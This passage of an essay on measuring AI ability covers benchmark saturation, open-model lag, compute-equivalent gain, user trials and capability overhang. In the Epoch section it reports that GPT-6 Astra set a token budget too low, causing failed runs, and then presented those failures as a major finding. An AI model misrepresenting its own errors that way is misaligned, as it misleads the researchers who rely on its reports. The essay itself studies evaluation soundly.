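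The ceiling also depends on how varied the questions are. In a simulation with ten invented models and thirty topics, the selector's advantage over the best single model was smallest when nearly all the questions were on one topic, and it grew steadily as the questions were spread more evenly across topics. A law office that asks only about contracts should therefore expect a smaller advantage from a selector than the benchmarks suggest.

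### Models that are never the best

A selector gains from a model only where that model beats all the others, and average scores don't show where that happens. *Lost in Aggregation* (Tschalzev, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2026) examined this for models that use tables of data to predict things such as whether a customer will cancel. Its benchmark has 27 models and 51 datasets. The paper calls a model irreplaceable on a dataset if its average result is the best and is significantly better than every other model's.

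Nine of the 27 models are irreplaceable on at least one dataset, but RealMLP, which led the benchmark when it was first published, is not among them. It reached the best level on only two datasets and ranked high mainly because it rarely did badly. Tschalzev and colleagues also added imaginary models to the rankings. A model that came sixth on every dataset would rank first by Elo rating, while one that came first on more than half the datasets and last on the rest would miss the top ten on four of the five usual measures.

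Someone who must pick one model and use it for everything is right to prefer the model that dependably places sixth, and Tschalzev and colleagues agree that averages are suitable for this choice. Someone who can try several models on her own data should care more about the frontier. Their classification is approximate because it treats two models as equal whenever the test detects no difference, even if the reason is too little data.

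### Months behind the state of the art

Comparisons with the state of the art are often given in months, especially for open-weight models, which anyone can download. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applies the lag formula above to an index that combines several hard benchmarks. GLM-5.2, an open model, scored 51 on it, a level that the closed model GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. At the time, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The 3.4 months is therefore the time since a closed model reached GLM-5.2's score, not a forecast of how long GLM will take to reach 60.

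*How far behind are open models* measures what it calls the backward-looking gap on 17 benchmarks. It sets thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five points, and records the time between the first closed model crossing each one and the first open model doing so. For example, DeepSeek R1 crossed several thresholds in January 2025 that OpenAI's o1-preview had crossed in September 2024, a lag of 4.3 months. The paper excludes thresholds that no open model has crossed yet, because their lag is still unknown.

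Open models lagged closed models by 4 to 6 months on benchmarks with public questions and by 8 to 10 months on private ones. A probable reason is that developers of open models train more on public questions, or very similar ones, than developers of closed models do. If so, the same score on a public benchmark would indicate less ability in an open model than in a closed one.

Some of the measured lag between open and closed models may come from how they are tested. Evaluators with private questions often run open models through outside companies that promise not to keep the data, and those companies sometimes serve a slightly faulty copy of the model, which can lower its score. The first model to cross a threshold is also more likely than others to have scored above its true ability by chance. If evaluators test more closed models than open ones, closed models get more chances to cross early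 by luck, which makes the lag look longer.

Other estimates of the lag fall in much the same range. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April on benchmarks from five fields and put it about eight months behind. On cybersecurity tasks, the UK AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The institute had measured lags of up to ten months through most of 2025. In October, a headline on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put the lag in cyber abilities at six to seven months.

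A statement that open models are "four months behind" is incomplete unless it specifies which tests the lag is measured on. A policymaker worried about cyberattacks and a business choosing a chatbot could reasonably use different lags for the same model.

Unlike a gap in points, a lag in months remains comparable when an index's scale changes. An earlier estimate by Epoch AI put open models three months and about 7 index points behind. The later one gives four months and 8 points, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap as slightly wider than in October 2025. The lag in months supports this, but the gap in points can't, because the index seems to have changed between the two estimates. The earlier estimate compares its 7 points with the step from o3 to GPT-5, but Epoch AI's later table puts those models less than three points apart, at 147.3 and 150.0.

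Measuring the gap in months also distorts it, because the result depends on how fast the frontier is moving. If frontier progress doubles in speed, a model that stays four months behind will trail by about twice as much ability.

### Compute-equivalent gain

An older measure compares an improved model with bigger models of the same kind. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compares prompts, tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning that researchers had tested on different benchmarks. Since gaining 10 points in mathematics may be a very different achievement from gaining 10 points on a quiz, the paper estimates how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement, which it calls the compute-equivalent gain.

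The calculation has four steps:

1. Measure the score p of a model trained with compute C, without the improvement.
2. Measure its score p* with the improvement.
3. Estimate the training compute C′ that a model would need to reach p* without the improvement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Suppose a model scores 40% on a benchmark without a calculator and 52% with one. If a model of the same kind needs five times the training compute to score 52% without a calculator, the calculator's compute-equivalent gain is 5.

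Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on published results, so most of their figures are lower bounds. For example, Toolformer is a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. It beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train, on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. Toolformer's gain on those tests is therefore above 20, but the published results don't show how far above.

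| Improvement | Gain in training compute | Where it applies | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt | over 26 times | One set of language tasks, less on others | 5 to 50 times |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | over 9 times | Many benchmarks | 10 times |
| Fine-tuning to use a web browser | over 13 times | One question-answering benchmark | Unchanged |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | over 26 times | One mathematics benchmark | 200 times |
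| Fine-tuning to follow instructions | over 3,900 times | Following instructions, with no gain on many language benchmarks | Unchanged |

Most of the gains in the survey were equivalent to increasing training compute more than fivefold, and some to increasing it more than twentyfold, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. UK AISI's 2025 elicitation protocol still describes such techniques as worth five to twenty times more training compute, probably based on this survey.

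The unit is particularly helpful for assessing rules that apply only to AI models trained with more than a set amount of compute. If an inexpensive improvement is equivalent to five times the training compute, a model well below the threshold can perform like an unimproved model above it. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest a safety buffer, so that protective measures start before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability.

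The figures measure gains on particular tasks, not general ability. A calculator helps a model only with arithmetic, whereas five times the training compute tends to improve it at nearly everything. A very large gain can also mean that extra training compute barely helps with the task. This probably explains the 3,900, since a bigger model still doesn't follow instructions very well if nobody has trained it to. Davidson and colleagues say it is unclear how much total improvement several methods would give when combined, so the gains can't safely be multiplied together.

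The numbers also come from models released in 2023 or earlier. For models that already reason before answering, the gain from chain-of-thought prompting may now be a factor close to 1. Updating the figures would be hard because step 3 needs a series of similar models with known training compute, and Epoch AI's table gives no training compute for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and the other closed models it lists from 2026.

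### Where absolute scores go wrong

Saturation is the most familiar problem with a fixed test. Once models solve nearly every question, the score no longer distinguishes between them, and any remaining errors may be in the test itself. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that some benchmarks have high error rates. If 3% of the answers in a test's key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 97%, and a model that scores 99% has probably been exposed to the key.

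Saturation also hides elicitation gaps, as it did for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 on the revised SWE-Bench Pro. A model that typically scores 96% can gain at most 4 points, even if better elicitation would improve its performance much more on harder tasks.

Time horizons can saturate too, because evaluators run out of long tasks. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 solved more than 80% of METR's tasks, and METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval extending to 60 hours. With an upper limit that high, the estimate isn't much use for showing that a model is safe.

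CAISI partly avoids the ceiling by measuring odds. It estimates one ability score per model from many tasks of different difficulty, on a scale where 200 points triple the odds of solving a given task. If a model solves a task half the time, 200 more points raise its success rate to 75%, another 200 to 90%, and another 200 to 96%. A small rise near the top of a test therefore counts as much as a large one in the middle.

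Such scales still need hard tasks to measure strong models. NIST's estimate of Kimi K3's cyber abilities has a wider margin of error than its estimates for other models, because it rests on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. An index that combines many tests also needs enough models to have taken the same tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* accepts that its combined score inherits the flaws of each test in it, and suggests leaving out unreliable tests or giving them less weight.

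Absolute scores also depend on the test protocol, including prompts, scaffolds and budgets. Even organisations that set out to run the same test get different results. A reader of *How far behind are open models* points out that on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, CAISI scored Claude Opus 4.6 at 63% and GPT-5.5 at 79%, while the benchmark's own team scored them at about 69% and 85%. Both sources gave the same ranking and the same gap between the models, but comparing one model's CAISI score with the other's score from the benchmark's team would misstate that gap by about six points. Of the 17 benchmarks in that analysis, only six had one independent evaluator running every model under comparable settings.

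Developers can also train for a test. Kapoor and colleagues argue that any task precise enough for a benchmark is precise enough to train on, and point out that Harbor, a widely used evaluation platform, is also a training platform. Keeping the test questions secret helps only partly, because the training tasks may closely resemble them. A high score would then accurately reflect performance on the test but be a poor guide to how well the system handles messier work.

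### Where relative measures go wrong

A relative measure can change when the model hasn't. Reflection AI, the developer of an open-weight model called Beam, combined benchmarks during development with a normalized score. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the score for each benchmark was

z = (s − f) / (h − f)

Here s is the model's raw score, f is the score of a model it should at least match, and h is the score of a stronger target model. A model that scores f gets 0, one that scores h gets 1, and one that scores above h gets more than 1.

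As Beam improved, the team replaced the upper reference with stronger models. Suppose f is 40, h is 80 and Beam scores 70, so z is 0.75. If a stronger model raises h to 90, z falls to 0.6, although Beam still scores 70. Reflection AI therefore warns that combined scores are comparable only if they use the same references.

Normalizing also changes how much an extra point on each benchmark adds to the average, even though benchmarks in the same category have equal weight. An extra point adds 0.5 to z on a test where the references score 70 and 72, but only 0.02 on one where they score 20 and 70. A team that used the average as its target would have a strong reason to work on the first test, where the extra point may be luck. Reflection AI's confidence intervals account for the choice of tasks but not for errors in the reference scores.

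A reference can stay still if it comes from mathematics. *The Endless Exam* (2026) gives models construction problems, such as finding the largest set of numbers with a certain property, and measures progress from a known construction h towards a limit b that mathematicians have proved nobody can pass:

gap closed = ln(a/h) / ln(b/h)

If the known construction has 100 elements, the limit is 200 and the model finds 150, it has closed about 58% of the gap on a logarithmic scale. A later model can't change the limit, although a better proof could lower it. The limit may be unreachable, since proving that no construction can exceed 200 doesn't prove that one with 200 exists. The benchmark has 64 problems with proven limits, but ordinary tasks, such as repairing a company's software, don't have proven limits.

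When a model is measured against a moving frontier, the gap can grow because the model is weak or because a rival has become strong. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) tried to separate these causes by predicting the strength of a developer's next model in an area from the strength of its current model and of the best rival. A stronger current model predicted a stronger successor (coefficient 0.36), while the rival's strength had no clear effect (−0.08, standard error 0.12). Developers improved more in areas where they lagged, but this seems to have had more to do with their own weak starting point than with the rival's lead. The study is observational, so it can't establish why.

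Ratios also hide low ability. A model that typically solves 9 tasks in 100 and can solve 10 achieves 90% of its best, which is higher than both A and B in the example above, so choosing by ratio alone would select the worst of the three.

Every measure of this kind is also wrong if its estimate of the best score is wrong. Too little searching for the best setup makes the share too high. If a second team gets a score of 90 from model A instead of 75, the share that A's users achieve falls from 80% to 67%, even though they still score 60. A lucky top score makes the share too low. If the setup that scored 75 would score only 66 on new tasks, the true share is 91%.

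Measuring typical performance as a share of the best score found gives evaluators an incentive to search less. A company that tries only one setup has a typical score equal to its best score, and so a share of 100%. If A's developers tried three setups and B's tried three hundred, B's lower share might only reflect a more extensive search. Comparing A's 80% with B's 74% is fair only if both teams used the same methods and budget and put about the same effort into finding the best setup.

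## How much ability goes unused in everyday work

A model's typical performance depends on what its developer provides and how people use it. Most benchmark runs leave out both, because the evaluator picks the settings and gives the model a complete description of each task. Trials with real users are slower and more expensive, and the best-known ones tested models that are now more than a year old.

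### What users receive

The newest models usually go to paying customers. OpenAI promised GPT-6 Astra to subscribers on four paid plans and to developers in its September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. Anthropic put Fable 5.2 on all its paid plans in November, according to *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026). Some models go to far fewer people. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing, and that OpenAI limits it to approved security customers.

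Safeguards also keep customers from using some of a model's ability. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* describes how Anthropic's researchers use Fable to automate much of their work on new AI models, while its safeguards stop customers from doing the same. Anthropic at first hid these safeguards to make them harder to get around, and disclosed them only after an outcry. Until then, a customer who got a poor answer couldn't tell whether it was caused by a safeguard or by the limits of the model.

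Defaults affect many more people than filters do. Until August 2025, ChatGPT users who wanted a model that reasons before answering had to pick one from a menu, and few did. OpenAI then launched GPT-5 with a router, software that decides whether to reason at length about each request. Within days, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the share of users who used reasoning each day had risen from under 1% to 7% on the free plan, and from 7% to 24% on the $20-a-month Plus plan. Users can't have become much more skilled in a few days, so most of the increase must have come from the change to the product. The router broke for part of launch day, which Altman said had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber".

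In April 2026, Anthropic described a longer decline in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Programmers had complained for weeks that its coding tool was getting worse, although the model was the same. On March 4, Anthropic had lowered the default effort level from high to medium, because at high the tool sometimes took so long that it seemed to have frozen. Its tests had shown only slightly worse results at medium, but users disagreed, and Anthropic restored the old default on April 7. It also found a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning, and a later instruction to write less that lowered scores by 3% on one internal test. The bug overlapped with the lower default for almost two weeks, so it's unclear from the complaints how much the lower default alone hurt quality.

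Effort settings can also decide which model leads a ranking. At its maximum setting, Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, with a score of 65. One level lower, it tied with its rivals at 62, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

### The public and medical cases

The largest measured gap between a model's results alone and its results with users comes from a University of Oxford trial, reported in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and what the patient should do. Some participants used one of three chatbot models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home,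 such as a search engine. The researchers also gave the full descriptions directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right next step |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People using a chatbot did no better than the control group. Models given all the facts named the condition correctly at least 60 percentage points more often than people using them did, but chose the right next step only about 12 points more often. The models' own mistakes were the larger problem in choosing the next step, since they were wrong about 44% of the time even with all the facts.

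The conversations showed problems on both sides. People often left out symptoms that a doctor would have asked about, and they didn't always include a relevant condition in their answer even when a chatbot had named it. Bean and colleagues also had a language model play the patient, but these simulated conversations did not predict how real people would fail.

All three models date from 2024. Newer ones may be better at asking for missing details, but higher medical exam scores wouldn't show that, since the 2024 models already did very well with complete descriptions. A later study (2025) by OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, tested software based on GPT-4o that checked clinicians' notes as they worked and warned them about possible mistakes. The study covered 39,849 patient visits. Doctors who reviewed a sample found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment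 errors among clinicians with the tool. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because finding errors in a clinician's notes is a different task from advising the public. But GPT-4o, which gave the public no measurable benefit, did help clinicians when the software supplied it with the facts and determined when to show warnings.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Safety evaluators run similar trials to find out whether AI would help an untrained person do dangerous laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. Over eight weeks, they attempted five laboratory tasks related to work with viruses. About 5.2% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group. That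 is roughly four people compared with five, and the difference isn't statistically significant.

With so few successes in either group, the trial could have missed a real benefit. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. In a combined estimate, its chance of success on a typical task was about 1.4 times the other group's, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have moderately lowered the chance of success or more than doubled it.

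A trial like this measures what novices got from mid-2025 models in the weeks they had, but safety decisions often depend on something else. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who run such trials. One complained that researchers conflate how well people use AI for a task today with how well they would use the same model after a few years of getting better at it. The biology trial is mainly evidence about today's users. Companies can also update a model or adjust its filters during a trial, which makes it unclear which system the results describe.

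### Experienced programmers

Subject expertise doesn't guarantee a benefit from AI either. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on open-source software they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster. A survey of these developers would therefore have shown a large gain despite the measured slowdown.

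METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported on it the following February. Ten of the original developers now took about 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For 47 new recruits the saving was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thought these figures probably understated the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and others held back the tasks where they expected it to help most. METR decided to redesign the experiment. The tools had probably improved, but the improvement gets harder to measure as people come to depend on them and fewer are willing to work without them.

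### Separating the user, the product and the model

A poor result may come from a limit of the model that nobody has found a way around, or the model's ability may have gone unused because of how the person used the system or how the company set it up.

The share of the elicitation gap assigned to each cause depends on the order in which someone measures them. For example, if an accounting firm tested one model on tax questions with two kinds of user and two products, the shares it assigned to user and product could depend on which it varied first.

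| | Plain chatbot | Agent with access to the client's files |
|---|---|---|
| New user | 30% | 65% |
| Trained user | 60% | 80% |

If nobody has done better than 80%, the gap for a new user with the chatbot is 50 points. Training her first adds 30 points, and the agent then adds 20. Giving her the agent first adds 35 points, and training then adds 15. Each improvement adds less when it comes second because the agent finds many of the facts that a trained user would have known to paste in. The last 20% of questions, which even the trained user with the agent gets wrong, count as the model's shortfall until someone finds a better method.

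The Oxford trial compared people conversing with models against models given the whole case, so it measured how much performance was lost in the conversation, but not how much of that loss came from the user or the product. In the Claude Code episode, the shortfall came almost entirely from the product. The cause is harder to assign in the biology trial because nobody tested skilled AI users with the same laboratory experience as the novices.

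*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes comparing the strengths and weaknesses that benchmarks show with those that users notice. If the two differ, users may be failing to get the performance that the benchmarks measured, perhaps because they don't know how to write a good prompt. Or the benchmark tasks may be unlike the users' work, in which case the apparent unused ability doesn't exist and better prompting wouldn't help much.

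### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried to avoid that second problem by testing models on its own staff's work. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. People graded the results against a list of what they would expect from an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

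*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65%. According to the paper, every one of these outputs would have gone back for revision, and the score doesn't mean the models are two-thirds of the way to doing the job, since they may have met the easier requirements. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as a major finding about the models it was testing. In a benchmark run by people, a researcher would have been there to notice the mistake.

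Epoch repeated the test with newer models in November, and none of six met the employee standard on any task (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. If the November round had about as many tasks as October's 11, no single task could explain the difference, because even a 100-point lead on one task would move the average by only 9 points. Two Claude models reached contractor level on one task, analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, and preferred their own output to better work by people.

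The 17 points may reflect ability in GPT-6.2 Astra that Epoch's tasks didn't bring out. The user reactions that Mowshowitz collected fit this reading fairly well. At Every, a company with about 30 staff, nobody who tried the model switched to it, and the team found that it stopped too soon when building whole programs. Some mathematicians and researchers with hard, well-defined problems were delighted. Others got good results by having another model assign it narrow tasks. But needing a second model to specify what the user wants is a weakness, and a buyer who plans to use Astra alone should go by the 65%.

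### Agents that succeed only some of the time

A single average also doesn't show whether the same request will work again. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on GAIA, a benchmark of research assistant tasks, and τ-bench, a simulation of airline customer service. They ran every task five times. They also reworded the instructions, changed data formats, made tools fail at random, and asked the agents how confident they were in their results.

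To measure consistency, they take the success rate p on each task and average this quantity over all the tasks:

consistency = (2p − 1)²

Consistency is 1 if an agent always succeeds or always fails at a task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks has a consistency of 1, while one with a 60% chance on every task has a long-run consistency of 0.04. If the second agent tries a task five times, it has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once but only an 8% chance of succeeding every time.

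Over the 24 months, accuracy rose a great deal but reliability only a little. Rabanser and colleagues combined consistency, robustness to changes and the quality of the agents' confidence estimates into one reliability score, which improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The agents coped well with broken tools, but many still did noticeably worse when the same request was reworded. Their confidence now matches their average success rate better, but on GAIA they have become no better at telling which of their answers are wrong, which is the information users most need when deciding what to check.

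Part of the slow progress may come from the measure. An agent that fails every time is perfectly consistent, so its consistency drops when it starts to solve hard tasks occasionally, even though it has become more useful. That could help explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest instead that this is because larger models know more ways to approach a task. The study covered only two benchmarks, with one scaffold on each.

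Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks but fails unpredictably on the rest can be a good assistant for someone who reviews its work, but not a good replacement for that person. Employers who understand this may use an agent for less than it can do, which is sensible as long as they can't predict which tasks it will fail.

### The argument that most ability goes unused

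"Capability overhang" is the usual name for ability that existing models have and people aren't drawing on. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defines it as the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them. The case that this gap is large and worth closing has four steps:

1. Current models can do much more than most people ask of them.
2. A minority of people already use them far more intensively.
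3. If everyone else did the same, they would get similar results.
4. So people and countries could gain a lot from existing models without waiting for better ones.

Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who studies AI at work, argued in a September 2026 essay in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, that models can reliably do weeks of human work when someone guides them well. He had GPT-6 Astra turn *Zork*, a text-only adventure game from 1977, into a 3D action game. Fable 5.1 reconstructed the writer Umberto Eco's library from videos, photographs and catalogues, placed about 5,000 identified books on its virtual shelves, and marked each one as certain, a guess or unknown. When Mollick asked Astra for a trailer for his new book, it made an animated film in 45 minutes using Blender, a professional 3D program he hadn't known it could operate. He thinks such projects would have taken people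 weeks.

These examples show that the models can sometimes do such things, but not how often, and Mollick notes flaws in the results. He also chose projects he knew a lot about, spotted mistakes and asked for second versions. He concludes that people who bring expertise, taste and a willingness to experiment get much more out of AI, so some of the unused ability depends on the user.

Tests without such a user give lower figures. In the Remote Labor Index, people judge whether an agent's work on 240 real freelance projects is at least as good as a professional's. Fable 5 met that standard on 16.1% of them, more than six times the best result eight months earlier, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. OpenAI's report cites a different test, GDPval, in which GPT-5.2 matched experts on about 70% of tasks. GDPval puts every necessary detail into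 the prompt. In GDPx, a newer test by the research firm SemiAnalysis, models must find the facts themselves, in one case among about 2,000 files. The best score at its launch in November was 12%, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, though GPT-6.2 Astra has since done better. The size of the overhang depends heavily on which of these tests is used to measure what AI can do.

The evidence that usage varies is much stronger. ChatGPT Plus subscribers at the 95th percentile used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median subscriber, and almost three times as many per message. If these ratios roughly multiply, heavy users also sent more than twice as many messages. OpenAI's own employees averaged 15 times as many reasoning tokens as the typical Plus user. Even among monthly users of the company's paid Enterprise product, 19% had never tried data analysis and 14% had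 never used reasoning. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* reports polling in which people who use AI at work mostly use it for only part of a task.

Companies also differ, and the gap is growing. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports that in June the top 10% of business customers generated 8.3 times as many output tokens per user as typical firms, up from 2.6 times in January. OpenAI ranks the firms by that same measure each month, so the top group is bound to be ahead, but that doesn't explain why its lead tripled. Agents probably explain the increase. Codex now produces 64% of the output tokens from OpenAI's business customers, because long tasks generate a lot of text. A firm that moved its routine work to agents would rise in this ranking even if the finished work were no better.

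### Heavy use and better results

None of these figures measures whether heavy users get better results. OpenAI calls its token count an imperfect proxy and says it doesn't measure the models' true ceiling, but other public statements from the company are less careful. OpenAI wrote that power users can produce more economically valuable work because of how they use AI. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote that they use seven times "the amount of intelligence", as quoted by Fortune (2026). heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* criticised the company for treating heavier use of reasoning as higher productivity, and noted that OpenAI would benefit most from the extra use.

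The kind of work people do may also determine how much reasoning they use. A programmer might use many reasoning tokens because her work is full of hard problems that software can check. Someone who wants recipes and help with emails may already get nearly everything the model can offer for those tasks. Extra computation also has diminishing returns, and in UK AISI's tests it improved performance on medical conversations by almost nothing.

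OpenAI's main evidence that heavier use helps is a survey of 9,000 workers, in which those who used more of the advanced features reported saving more time. Such reports can be wrong, since the developers in METR's study also reported saving time while they were losing it. To test whether heavier use helps, researchers would have to train a random half of a firm's ordinary users, or raise the default settings for that half, and have the work judged by someone who doesn't know which users were in which half.

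People leave features and computation unused, and a few skilled users get impressive results. But there is little direct evidence that most others would get similar results by using AI more, and the Oxford trial suggests that access alone may bring no benefit.

### Would better elicitation find much more?

Everyday overhang is the gap between the performance ordinary users get from an AI system and what the best known methods can get. AI safety researchers also debate how far the best known methods fall short of the best possible ones, a gap that is harder to observe.

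People who believe models have a large hidden reserve of ability point to GPT-3. When OpenAI released it in 2020, nobody knew most of what people would later get it to do. Companies have since kept moving on quickly to the next model instead of studying the one they had. People with this view expect today's models to look just as underused in three years, and they think it proves very little that a sceptic can't name an example of unused ability now. They worry about safety rules that take effect when a model reaches a certain level of ability, because if tests miss a large reserve, a model could be well past that level by the time anyone measures it there. To prevent this, evaluators would have to be better at elicitation than everyone who later works on the model, and if its weights are public, nobody can take it back.

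Their opponents reply that the situation has changed since GPT-4 because developers now use reinforcement learning to train models on huge numbers of tasks that software can check. Training itself searches for ways to succeed at these tasks, so few easy gains should remain on that kind of work. They concede that models may be less well elicited on messier work, where goals are hard to check. For safety purposes, they would assume that a model could do as well on messy tasks as on checkable ones. Using far more computation might give results that would otherwise be 6 to 12 months away, but it would cost too much for most uses.

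They also object to counting very detailed prompts as elicitation, because the person who writes the prompt may be doing most of the work.

One of their questions can be checked against data, namely whether the best models of 6, 12 or 18 months ago could match today's, given the best possible elicitation. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4 came close to matching Claude Opus 4.5, released six months later, but only with extra computation. In the survey of scaffolds described earlier, Sonnet 4 scored at most 72.7%, below Opus 4.5's lowest score of 76.8%. When Anthropic had Sonnet 4 make several attempts at each task and chose among them automatically, it scored 80.2%, close to Opus 4.5's highest score of 80.9%. This fits the opponents' estimate of what heavy computation can achieve. Opus 4.5 would probably gain from several attempts too, so the result doesn't show that the two models are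 equal.

The answer could change if elicitation includes large amounts of new training. Reasoning models, which appeared in 2024, were a big improvement that came largely from further training and not from much larger models. If that training counts as elicitation, the earlier models had substantial unused ability. But Harding and Sharadin would count the result as a new model, so some of the disagreement is about which methods belong in E.

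A recent result seems to conflict with the view that little ability goes unused on checkable tasks. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard setup and 100% in one that the benchmark's team calls a provider adapter, which also cost about a sixth as much to run. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol went from 54.9% to 98.2%, a larger gain than in any of the scaffold comparisons described earlier. Mowshowitz reports both results but doesn't explain what the adapter changes. People who use these models through OpenAI's own products may already have the better setup. If so, the standard test underestimated the performance that ordinary users already get.

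For messy work, the evidence is mostly anecdotal. In 2025 Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its office. The model lost money, and Anthropic attributed many of its mistakes to missing scaffolding, such as better business tools. The shop did much better in a second trial later that year, but Anthropic had upgraded the model as well as the tools, so the trial doesn't show how well the original model could have run the shop.
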